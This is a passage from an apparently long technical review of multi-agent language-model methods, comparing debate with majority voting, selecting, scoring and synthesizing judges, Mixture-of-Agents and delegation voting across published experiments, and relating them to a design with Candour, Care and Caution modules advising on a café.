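| Majority vote | 99.0% | 79.4% | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote had the best average with both models, although it used five calls while the simultaneous debate used fifteen. Longer debates didn't help. Qwen's average in the simultaneous protocol fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

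With Qwen, the vote's lead over debate comes entirely from the arithmetic benchmark. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averages 73.2% and the two-round simultaneous debate averages 73.4%. With Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead of the best debate even when arithmetic is excluded.

Voting works unusually well on arithmetic. One copy of Qwen answers 81.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly. If the copies' errors were independent and no two copies gave the same wrong answer, the most common of five answers would be right about 99.5% of the time, which is close to the vote's actual score of 99.0%. On the medical questions, the copies probably share the same gaps in knowledge, and the vote added less than one percentage point.

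Centralised debate did worse than a single agent. With Qwen it averaged between 65.5% and 66.7%, depending on the number of rounds. It lost accuracy mostly on calculations, and did about as well as the other protocols on medicine and common sense. A small model that rewrites the other agents' arithmetic can apparently introduce errors. This is a risk of having a small model write the synthesis, although a stronger one might avoid it.

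The researchers also tried a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a team of three GPT-4 agents, and debate had no clear advantage with either. Their test with personas is more relevant here. On the school mathematics problems, a team of an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% by vote and at most 89.0% by debate. On the medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% by debate and 82.4% by vote, a difference of five questions out of 272. These personas are occupations, so the result may not carry over to temperaments such as Candour and Care.

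Two of the tests are closer to giving advice, but neither provides much evidence on whether debate helps. When Qwen had to pick the better of two replies, every method scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. Qwen also summarised 30 news articles. The researchers couldn't take a vote on summaries, so they measured how many words the best agent's summary shared with a reference text in each round. The overlap hardly changed, but it is a crude measure of quality.

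The same paper casts some doubt on Du and colleagues' early finding that ChatGPT did better by debate than by vote. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen on the school mathematics problems and extracted its final answers in two ways. With the extraction method from Du's paper, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told every agent to state its final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older method marked many correct answers wrong because the program couldn't find them in the text. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read, though this doesn't prove that the ChatGPT results have the same fault.

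### Why counting answers doesn't help on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how an agent responds to its peers' answers. The agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. For example, an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. It then reads one answer from a peer with the same belief and adds 1 to the count for that answer.

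With probability 0.6 the peer is right, the counts become (4, 2), and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, the counts become (3, 3), and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief after reading is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,

which is where it started. The same holds for any number of answers. If the counts add up to S, the belief is p, and the agent reads n answers from peers who also hold p, its expected new belief is (Sp + np)/(S + n) = p. This is what makes debate a martingale: any one debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average the movements cancel.

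Debate can make the group's vote worse even when it leaves the average module as accurate as before. In the earlier example, three independent modules that are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority vote. If a debate brings all three to the same answer but leaves each one's chance of being right at 70%, the vote is also right only 70% of the time, because the modules are now always right or wrong together.

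The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that agents count their peers' answers without assessing the arguments. In the model, an answer adds 1 to its count whether the reasoning behind it is excellent or absurd. People who build debate systems hope instead that a module will notice the faulty step in another's calculation. If a right answer came with a better argument and added 2 to its count, the expected belief in the example would rise from 0.6 to about 0.63.

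The model also assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. This holds for identical copies that all read one another. The researchers show that it can fail in a ring, although their measurements there stayed close to the prediction. It also fails when the modules run on different models. Suppose an agent with counts (3, 2) exchanges one answer with a better agent that has counts (4, 1). The weaker agent's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633, and the stronger agent's falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so their average is still 0.7. If the stronger agent has counts (8, 2) instead, its belief changes less, and the average rises to 0.708. Debate can therefore improve the average even among agents that only count answers, if the more accurate agents change their beliefs less than the others do, but it lowers the average if the less accurate agents are the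 ones that change less.

To test the prediction, the researchers plotted the agents' average accuracy from round to round and found nearly flat lines. But the first plotted round may come after the agents' first exchange, since Qwen agents averaged 54.0% on sums in that round, whereas a single agent scored 81.4% before any exchange. If so, reading each other's work made the agents much worse at sums, which the model doesn't predict.

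The researchers then tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's two-round average to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from a plain vote. In an artificial version, an agent that found the correct answer never changed it again, and the average after five rounds was 82.9%. Real systems don't have the correct answers, but this result indicates how much debate could improve with a reliable way of recognising them.

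### Tests with equal budgets

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran one of the largest budget-matched comparisons of debate and voting. They tested 23 open models from eleven vendors, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice, giving nine answers in total. The researchers compared this with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

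On four tasks with known answers, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate and the vote were nearly tied on arithmetic, school mathematics and academic questions. On common-sense questions, the vote scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote. The agents wrote about the same amount in both conditions, but in the debates they also had to read each other's answers.

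Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Debate therefore moved answers towards the truth on average, which a martingale would not do. But it gained no more from six revised answers than the vote gained from six extra independent ones.

Mixing different models didn't change the overall result. The researchers formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, and a second set of questions gave almost the same difference. Teams of only strong models scored 0.4 points higher by debating than by voting, while several weaker combinations scored two or three points lower. Mixed teams overturned a wrong majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. But using different models also improves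 a vote, without any discussion.

The researchers' personas were deliberately eccentric, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans". Debates between them averaged 81.9%, 2.5 points lower than debates without personas. To test whether the characters were failing to understand each other, the researchers measured how similar each model's internal representations of the personas were and assembled teams ranging from nearly identical to very different. Teams of nearly identical personas lost the most accuracy, 7.3 points on common sense, and the most varied teams lost less. Playing any character at all seems to distract a small model from the question. Stronger models lost less, and with Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the test, the persona debates scored higher than the vote, with 87% against 83% on academic questions and 91% against 89% on common sense. This result comes from one model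 on 100 questions per task, but it leaves open the possibility that today's large models can play a sceptic without losing accuracy.

In one free-text task, models wrote short biographies of 40 computer scientists, and a panel of other models checked the claims against reference articles. Among the claims that could be checked, 55.6% were correct after debate, compared with 64.6% of those pooled from nine independent biographies. The pooling accounts for part of the difference.

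Two technical faults nearly distorted these results, in opposite directions. A debate's transcript grows every round, and for some models it filled the space available for text, so they returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. When the researchers gave the models more room, the gap between debate and the vote shrank from 1.8 points in the vote's favor to 0.06 points. On a set of very hard science questions, a limit on output length cut off some models' reasoning and hurt the independent answers more, so debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points. After the researchers corrected this, debate trailed by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Anyone who builds a long debate should at least check that every module still returns an answer in the last round.

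In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether reading peers' answers contributes anything to a debate. In their debates, ten copies of a model answered a question, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's. In the comparison condition, called isolated self-correction, each copy reread only its own answer before revising it. Both conditions used the same number of model calls and ended with a vote.

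| Model | Hard word problems: debate | Hard word problems: alone | Hard exam questions: debate | Hard exam questions: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower in all six comparisons, though both of Llama's differences could be due to chance. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. In a third condition, the copies read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen then scored 63.2% on the word problems, significantly more than the 58.8% it scored when the reasoning was about the problem at hand. The researchers point out that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic steps.

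The copies often just followed the majority. On the exam questions, Qwen copies gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Ministral had a different weakness on the word problems, where copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. The set-up may have contributed, since each copy saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, roughly a hundred words, which leaves little argument to assess. Peers also appeared in order of their stated confidence, and the copies were especially likely to follow the first one. These conditions come close to the mere counting in Choi's model.

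### Where debate did better

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found a benefit from debate in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They adapted an experiment in which small groups of people discuss a question in a chat room. Their groups consisted of three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages of about seven words, in random order, for up to ten rounds or until they all declared the same answer. No model could see the others' answers at the start, so it could learn about them only through the conversation.

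In the simplest task, the models looked at 14 photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it contained. The average of a group's three opening estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, while the estimate the group agreed on was off by a factor of about 2.5. The models also rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. The groups' agreed ratings matched the human decisions slightly better than the averages of their opening ratings did. In forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup, aggregated group forecasts were more accurate than the average of the individual forecasts in 31 of 44 cases. The result was similar when the models rated the safety of another AI system's behaviour.

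The comparison did not match the amount of computation. The researchers averaged the opening answers without further model calls, while a group could use up to 30 more calls on its conversation. Their figures for the jar allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. They measured error on a logarithmic scale and squared it. A single opening estimate had an average error of 0.230, and the average of three had 0.195. More answers from the same models would remove only random scatter, and the drop of 0.035 implies that scatter makes up at most about 0.018 of the remaining error. Even an unlimited number of opening estimates would therefore leave an error of at least 0.177, whereas the groups' agreed estimates had 0.164. Extra sampling could have matched a little over half of the gain from talking, but probably not all of it.

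The researchers also tested whether the models needed to talk by letting each one see the other two models' estimates and revise its own without discussion. This improved the estimates, but less than conversation did. The messages, though only seven words each, must have carried something that a count of answers leaves out.

Groups of three copies of one model did not detectably improve by talking, either on the jar or on the 20 papers where the researchers tried it. The researchers interpret this as evidence that discussion helps only when the models are different. But on three of the tasks, the best single model answering alone was more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus (Gemini on the jar and the football, Claude on the papers). So, as with a vote, mixing models mainly helps a designer who has no test questions for finding the best one.

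Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, report that debate helped even between identical copies of a model. The task was to infer product details that the listing doesn't state, such as neckline style, from a picture and a title. They compared a five-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o, counting the opening round, with a vote among ten independent answers, so both methods made ten calls per product. Debate scored 87.91% on 1,610 products and the vote 86.69%. Debate used more input tokens, however, because the copies had more text to read.

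The 87.91% is probably too high. Another table in the paper gives 86.83% for the same two copies after five rounds, and the scores for the separate product categories in that table average about 87.2%. Taking each category's best score across all the debate lengths gives exactly the higher figure, and the vote's score could not be raised this way. After five rounds, debate's real lead over the vote was therefore between 0.1 and 0.5 points, or roughly two to eight products.

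Shorter debates seem to work better. Two copies that exchanged answers only once scored 87.42% with four calls per product, more than the vote scored with ten calls. The researchers chose this setting after seeing the results on the same products, so it needs to be tested on different ones. The result is still the best evidence here that a brief exchange can beat a larger vote.

### Voting after a debate or waiting for agreement

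A debate needs a rule for when to stop and what to return. The system can run a fixed number of rounds and then count the answers, or it can continue until the modules agree. The second rule is attractive for a system with a single persona because it leaves no disagreement for the persona to reconcile. But models agree very easily. In the chat rooms, all 600 groups that rated papers reached a consensus, as did 167 of the 168 groups that looked at the jar.

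Agreement reached through debate isn't good evidence that the answer is right. On the exam questions Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies supported the leading answer after a debate, compared with 81.7% when they worked alone, but the debates were six points less accurate. Choi and colleagues also cite a comparison of decision rules by Kaesberg and colleagues, in which more rounds of debate made the results worse.

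One simple precaution is to keep the opening drafts, because a judge that receives only the final drafts can't tell whether the modules agreed from the start or only after debate. If all three modules advised against the café before reading each other's drafts, their agreement means more than if Candour and Caution adopted Care's view in the third round.

Another option is to ask each module for a private answer after the discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did this, telling the models that they could keep their first answer, adopt the group's or give a new one. In the jar task, the private estimates were at least as accurate as the group's for all 14 photographs. In the paper-rating task they were no better, because the models nearly always repeated the agreed rating. The extra step requires one more call per module, so it makes more sense for estimates than for verdicts.

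### When a debate is worth its cost

Much of the disagreement between these results arises because researchers compared debate with different baselines. Debate usually beats a single answer, but most of its advantage disappears when it is compared with a vote among the same number of answers. The remaining differences seem to depend on the models, the number of rounds and the task.

Using different models does not guarantee that debate will help. Mixed groups gained from discussing questions about jars and football, but mixed teams did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions when they debated than when they voted. The difference is probably due to the form of the answers. One wild estimate distorts an average, and if all the models guess too low, averaging more of them doesn't help. Discussion gives the models a chance to notice both problems. In a multiple-choice vote, a lone wrong answer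 is already outvoted. This explanation is a guess, since none of these researchers tested both methods on both kinds of question.

The evidence on the number of rounds is more consistent. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the length of debates in ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% for the opening answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through three more. The two GPT-4o copies in the product task were also close to their peak accuracy after one exchange. From the third round on, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

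A vote is hard to beat when the errors are random slips, as in arithmetic. Debate is more likely to beat it when the modules draw on different information, for example when one relies on a product's picture and another on its title. The café question is more like the second case, since Care's draft may leave out the rent and Candour's may leave out the user's family. The three drafts are also paragraphs of advice, which can't be counted like votes. The realistic alternative to a debate is a judge that reads only the opening drafts, and none of these experiments compared the two for personal advice.

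The benefit of debate also depends on the modules' abilities. In the product task, the weaker models gained most. Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, improved by 4.6 points and GPT-4o by 1.7, while response time roughly doubled for both. When GPT-4o debated with the weaker Llama 3.2, Llama corrected many of its answers, but GPT-4o often changed right answers to wrong ones. A designer with one strong module and two weak ones could let the weak ones read the strong one's draft without showing it theirs. This would protect the best draft, but it would also prevent the strong module from learning what it had missed.

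Huang and Caragea recommend keeping debate short by default, adding rounds only for difficult cases, and stopping when the last round has improved accuracy by less than a set amount. A running system can't apply that last rule directly, because it has no correct answers to measure accuracy against, but it can check whether the opening drafts disagree. For the café, each module could add a one-word verdict to its draft, such as "go", "wait" or "stop", and the system would start an exchange only if the verdicts differed. If they differed on 30% of requests, three modules would make an average of 3.9 calls before the judge's, instead of six with an exchange every time.

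This shortcut skips debate when all the modules make the same mistake. That probably loses little, because modules that agree from the start have few objections to exchange. The shortcut would also miss drafts that reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons, such as "stop" because the rent is too high and "stop" because the user has small children. The judge should therefore still read the full drafts.

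## How the judge turns several drafts into one answer

A judge that has the full drafts can decide whether the debate should continue, select one draft, score every draft, or write a new answer from all of them (synthesis). Many systems give one model two of these jobs, but each job fails in a different way.

### Ending the debate

A judge that decides when to end a debate reads the debate so far and returns a yes or a no. In an early example, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, the judge ends the debate once it finds a solution in the history. If it hasn't found one after three rounds, it extracts an answer.

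The researchers tested this on Chinese sentences that a literal translation gets wrong. One sentence uses a verb meaning "eat up" to describe destroying an enemy division. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both translated the verb literally, while a debate among copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo produced "eliminate". On sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators rated the debate's translations 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4 alone and 3.14 for GPT-3.5-Turbo alone.

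Letting the judge choose when to stop the debate seems to have helped. When the judge had to extract an answer after a fixed number of rounds, one round worked best, but it still scored lower than debates the judge could end itself. Most debates stopped after one round, and harder sentences took longer.

The choice of model for the debaters affected translation quality more than the choice for the judge. With Vicuna-13B, a small open model, in every role, the translations scored 3.20. Using GPT-3.5-Turbo only as the judge raised the score to 3.25, while using it only for the debaters raised it to 3.47. With GPT-3.5-Turbo in every role, the score was 3.69. Adding debaters lowered the score to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. The researchers read about a tenth of those debates and found that debaters forgot one another's views and that the judge had more trouble extracting an answer from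 the longer text. Today's models handle long texts much better, so this result may be out of date.

A judge that only ends the debate can't correct a wrong answer that both debaters agree on. It has no answer key, so "solution obtained" means only that it judged the debate history convincing. For advice questions like the café one, a designer could ask the judge something easier to check, such as whether the last round raised a new objection.

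### Selecting one draft

A selecting judge reads the request and the drafts, then returns the label of one draft. If every draft is wrong, even a perfect judge will return a wrong answer. Suppose three modules are each right 70% of the time and fail independently. All three are wrong on 0.3³, or 2.7%, of questions, so a perfect judge would be right on 97.3%. If they instead give identical answers on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, all three are wrong on 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.027, or 19.1%, and a perfect judge would be right on only 80.9%.

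Real judges are not perfect, and Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, work out how good one has to be before a varied team is worth having. Let M be the average quality of the team's drafts, O the average quality of the best draft on each question, and Q the average quality of the drafts the judge selects. The judge's skill is

s = (Q − M) / (O − M).

Picking at random gives s = 0, and always finding the best draft gives s = 1. Now let μ be the quality of a single strong model that could have answered alone. The team beats that model only if s exceeds

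s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

Suppose the strong model's answers average 7 out of 10, the team's drafts average M = 6, and the best draft for each task averages O = 8. Then s* = (7 − 6)/(8 − 6) = 0.5, so to beat the strong model, the judge has to close more than half of the gap between the score of a random draft and that of the best one. In a pilot with eight tasks, the researchers estimated s* at 0.57. Adding a weak module lowers M, which raises s*, but if the module's draft is occasionally the best, it also raises O, which lowers s*.

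Selection also can't combine the good parts of several drafts.

### Scoring drafts against a rubric

A scoring judge reads the request, one draft and a written standard, and returns a number. A separate rule then turns the numbers into a decision, usually by taking the draft with the highest score. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten such judges, each with its own rubric for a quality such as truthfulness, harmlessness, clarity or creativity. The truthfulness rubric runs from 0 to 4, and a single plainly false core claim limits the score to 0.9. The truthfulness judge must ignore tone and usefulness because other judges cover them.

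The simplest way to combine ten scores is to average them. But an average treats every judge as equally important and assumes that they all use the scale in the same way, so a draft can make up for a false claim by being charming. Sprejer and colleagues trained two kinds of program to combine the scores instead. With x₁ to x₁₀ for the ten scores, the generalised additive model computes

f(x) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s₁₀(x₁₀),

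where each sⱼ is a smooth curve fitted to the training data. The curve for truthfulness could rise steeply at the bottom of the scale and then flatten, for example, so that avoiding falsehoods counts for more than perfect precision. The other program is a small neural network,

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

in which W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are fitted numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network can also learn interactions, such as conciseness mattering only in a truthful answer.

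Both programs learned to predict how much a simulated reader would like an answer. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, played 14 readers, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 answers, one of these characters was chosen at random to rate it. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those ratings that each method explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating.

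| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Fitted straight line | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The linear model, which only rescales the scores, accounts for more than half of the gain over the plain average. The neural network, which includes interactions, improved very little on the additive model, which uses only separate curves. A designer who wants to see why one draft won can therefore use the additive model while losing almost no accuracy.

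The results depended more on whose ratings the program learned to predict. The additive model scored 0.695 when it predicted the average rating of all 14 characters. When it was trained on one character at a time, its scores ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Some people's preferences may therefore be much harder to predict from a fixed set of rubrics, which would be a problem for an adviser built for one particular person.

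The researchers also distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them too harsh or too generous. The plain average lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned programs stayed fairly stable. The learned programs were less robust to bad training data, and their R² fell below 0.40 when half of the simulated raters avoided the ends of the scale.

In the additive model, truthfulness, instruction-following and clarity were among the most important judges, and harmlessness was among the least. Sprejer and colleagues call this concerning for safety. But they measure importance as one minus a p-value, which indicates how certain it is that a judge matters rather than how much it matters. Few of the sampled answers may have been harmful, in which case the harmlessness scores would have had little predictive value. A program trained this way could still learn to ignore a module like Caution.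 Researchers have also trained aggregators for moral judgements, where that danger is more serious.

Scoring can't reward anything the rubrics leave out, and it can't improve the drafts. This experiment also didn't test whether the highest-scoring draft is the best one, which is what matters most to a user.

### Mixture-of-Agents, layer by layer

In synthesis, the judge reads the request and all the drafts and writes an answer of its own. The best-known design is Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, built from six open models that are now old. Its main version has three layers:

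1. All six models answer the request independently.
2. Each of the six receives the request and all six answers, with an instruction to synthesise them, and writes a new answer.
3. One model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, reads the six new answers and writes the reply.

The models in the middle layer are thus modules and judges at once. In the paper's notation, with x₁ for the request and Aᵢ,ⱼ for the j-th model in layer i, the output of a layer is

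yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ [Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ)] + x₁, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ.

The symbol ⊕ stands for putting the layer's answers in the synthesis prompt, and + stands for attaching the original request. The prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong, and an instruction to write a refined reply that doesn't simply copy them. *Attention-MoA* (2026), which describes a later variant, uses almost the same wording.

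Wang and colleagues tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted to correct for such graders' bias towards long answers. The three-layer system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 43.9% for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat alone. A cheaper version with two layers and a smaller final model scored 59.3%. On a separate test of twelve writing and reasoning skills, the synthesised answers were better than Qwen's own on most of the skills, but slightly wordier.

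The researchers then had the final model read the same six drafts and only pick the best one. This ranker did significantly worse than synthesis, so the synthesizing model was doing more than finding a good draft and repeating it. The synthesized answers did tend to resemble the better drafts more than the worse ones. In one example, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth", and the reply combined one draft's facts about the two musicians with another's about the song's weeks at the top of the charts. In another example, no draft was good, and the synthesis still scored higher than any of them.

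The same models differed a lot in how well they wrote drafts and how well they merged them. The figures below are from two-layer systems. In the "as module" column, each model supplies drafts for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat to merge. In the "as judge" column, each model merges drafts from all six models.

| Model | As module | As judge |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 8x22B | 63.8% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.6% | 45.0% |
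| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| DBRX | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 53.3% | 59.3% |

WizardLM supplied the best drafts but was a mediocre judge. It scored 51.3% alone, and reading five other models' drafts hardly improved on that. Mixtral, Llama 3 and DBRX did worse as judges than WizardLM did alone, even though WizardLM's draft was among those they read. A system with one of these three as judge would have scored higher by always returning WizardLM's draft. The main limit of synthesis is that the reply depends on the judge's own writing ability, so a weak judge can spoil a strong draft. This probably also explains the poor arithmetic in the centralised debates.

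### Several drafts from one strong model

Mixing different models may not have been needed. Wang and colleagues report 56.7% for six drafts from a single model, exactly the figure in that table for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as a module, so each figure in that column probably comes from six drafts by one model. If so, six WizardLM drafts led to a score of 63.8%, compared with 61.3% for drafts from six different models.

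In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe Self-MoA, a method that draws several drafts from the strongest available model and merges them with the usual synthesis prompt. The drafts differ because sampling is random. With six WizardLM drafts, Self-MoA scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for the two-layer mixture. Wang and colleagues had reported 61.3% for the same mixture, which would reduce Self-MoA's lead from 6.6 points to 4.4.

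Li and colleagues next used three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six drafts, and the general-knowledge model merged the drafts each time.

| Method | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA, general model merges | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
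| Self-MoA, specialist merges | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On general knowledge, Self-MoA and the best mixture were practically tied. On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than the specialist alone. In mathematics, even Self-MoA lost accuracy when the general model merged the drafts, and it gained only 0.2 points over a single answer when the specialist merged them.

To separate the effects of good drafts and varied drafts, the researchers measured about 70 sets of drafts, changing both the models and the sampling temperature. They fitted the equation

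t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the accuracy after synthesis, q the average accuracy of the drafts, and d their diversity, measured as roughly the number of distinct answers among the six. They put q and d on comparable scales, so α and β give the points gained when each rises by one standard deviation and the other stays fixed. For quality the gain was 2.6 points on general knowledge, 4.5 on code and 4.7 on mathematics. For diversity it was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. The equation accounted for 69% to 77% of the variation.

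Diversity helped on all three benchmarks, but less than quality did. On code, it would take more than three standard deviations of extra diversity to offset a drop of one standard deviation in quality. If this carries over to personality modules, running three of them on the strongest model would probably work better than running them on three models of unequal strength, as long as the personality prompts don't make the model worse at the task.

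Mixing drafts from different models helped in a few narrow cases. In one, the researchers pooled the three benchmarks and hid from the system which one each question came from, so no model was best at everything. Six drafts from the code model, the best on average, scored 59.69% after synthesis. Two of the 13 mixtures of code and mathematics drafts scored higher, at 59.86% and 60.04%, but with 13 attempts, margins this small could easily be luck. The gain was larger, around 2 points, when the system had already merged 30 drafts from one model and then received drafts from another that was about equally accurate. If the second model was 5 points weaker, the result fell by more than 1.5 points.

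### Whether synthesis erases the differences

Merging drafts into one answer can drop what made a draft distinctive. *Empirical Cumulative Distribution Function Clustering for LLM-based Agent System Analysis* (2026) reports the criticism that merging eliminates the diversity of the original opinions.

Maryanskyy and colleagues gave teams of three models 42 mostly open-ended tasks, including writing stories, writing policy on organ allocation and emergency triage, and summarizing a crisis for a company's board. In one version, a panel of three judges compared the drafts in pairs and selected one. In another, the three models voted for the best draft. In a third, Claude Sonnet wrote a synthesis of the drafts. The table shows how often each version's answer beat a single answer from Claude Opus. Ties count as half, so 50% means no difference.

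| Team and method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro: judges select | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Same team: modules vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Same team: synthesis | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| Three copies of Opus: judges select | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku: judges select | 92.9% | 72.6% |

The original judges had also selected the drafts, so they were partly confirming their own choices. With two judges that had played no part in the selection, the lead over a single answer shrank from 31 points to 11. The methods ranked in almost the same order, with synthesis still last.

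The researchers conclude that synthesis "averages" while selection "picks". But Claude Sonnet, a weaker model than Opus, wrote every synthesis, while the selected drafts came from Opus, GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The test therefore compares models as well as methods, and Wang and colleagues had already shown how much the choice of writing model matters. Their ranker was also weaker than this panel, because it chose among all six drafts in a single step. The two results may not contradict each other, but a fair test would need the same strong model in both jobs.

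In the bottom row of the table, replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Haiku appears to have improved the team and cut its cost by more than half. Maryanskyy and colleagues think a weak draft makes the best draft easier to spot. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the swap removed GPT-5.4 as well as adding Haiku, so the comparison needs repeating.

The result for three copies of Opus is puzzling next to Self-MoA's. The independent judges called every comparison in that row a tie, while Li and colleagues gained more than 12 points by merging six drafts from WizardLM. One model's drafts may differ in details that a writer can use but that don't make any draft clearly better than the others. The judges may also have missed small differences, as the researchers acknowledge.

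*The Interaction Tax* (2026) examines more directly what happens to varied proposals. On a mathematical optimisation problem named after Paul Erdős, GPT-4o proposed the same constant function in every run. That function scored best, so the synthesis always settled on it, whatever structured alternatives Claude and Gemini had proposed. On a molecule-design task, the synthesis correctly kept the best proposal because its advantage was obvious. Across all the tasks, synthesis did not reliably help or hurt.

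In the Erdős case, the answer that remained also scored highest on the task, so the loss matters only to someone who wanted to see other approaches. A user asking about a café may well want to see them. If Care and Caution both write gentle drafts, a synthesis could reduce Candour's "you lose money at half-full tables" to a remark about careful budgeting, and a grader who sees only the reply might not notice. A builder can test for this by listing each draft's main points and checking which appear in the reply.

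### Votes that modules can pass on

A majority vote gives an uncertain answer the same weight as a firm one. In delegation-based aggregation, a voter keeps part of its vote and passes the rest to others. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested this without a judge. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answer each question 128 times and divided the answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its own most common answer. The method then works as follows:

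1. A group's confidence, α, is high if its eight answers agree and low if they scatter. The group keeps the share α of its vote for its own answer.
2. It passes the remaining 1 − α to other groups, giving more to those whose written reasoning resembles its own. A second model converts the reasoning into lists of numbers so that a program can measure the resemblance.
3. Those groups keep and pass on what they receive in the same way, until all the weight rests on answers.

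The researchers derived when this overturns a majority. Suppose k groups favour answer A and m favour B, with n = k + m. Let λ be the share of its passed-on weight that a side sends to the other side, and let r = (1 − α)/α. B wins if

n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m.

In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten reached their answer by unrelated routes, while the six reasoned alike. Average confidence was 0.287 in the majority and 0.327 in the minority, which gives r values of 2.49 and 2.06. Of the weight they passed on, the majority sent 53.4% to the other side and the minority sent 48.1%. The left side of the inequality is therefore about 5.4, which exceeds the margin of 4, so the minority won. A majority cannot be overturned if it is confident enough. With 12 groups against 4, an average confidence of at least two thirds in the majority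 is enough, whatever the pattern of delegation.

On 12,032 multiple-choice questions, delegation was right on 42.2% and the majority vote on 40.7%. When only one of the two was right, it was delegation on 366 questions and the vote on 185. At least one of the 16 groups had the right answer on only 44.7% of questions, so no method of choosing among their answers could have done much better. Delegation fails when the model is consistently wrong, because it treats a wrong answer given eight times as a confident one. Asking the model directly whether its answer was true worked even worse, slightly below chance. This is a reason to be wary of systems that rank modules by their stated confidence, as Chao's does, although a larger model may judge itself better.

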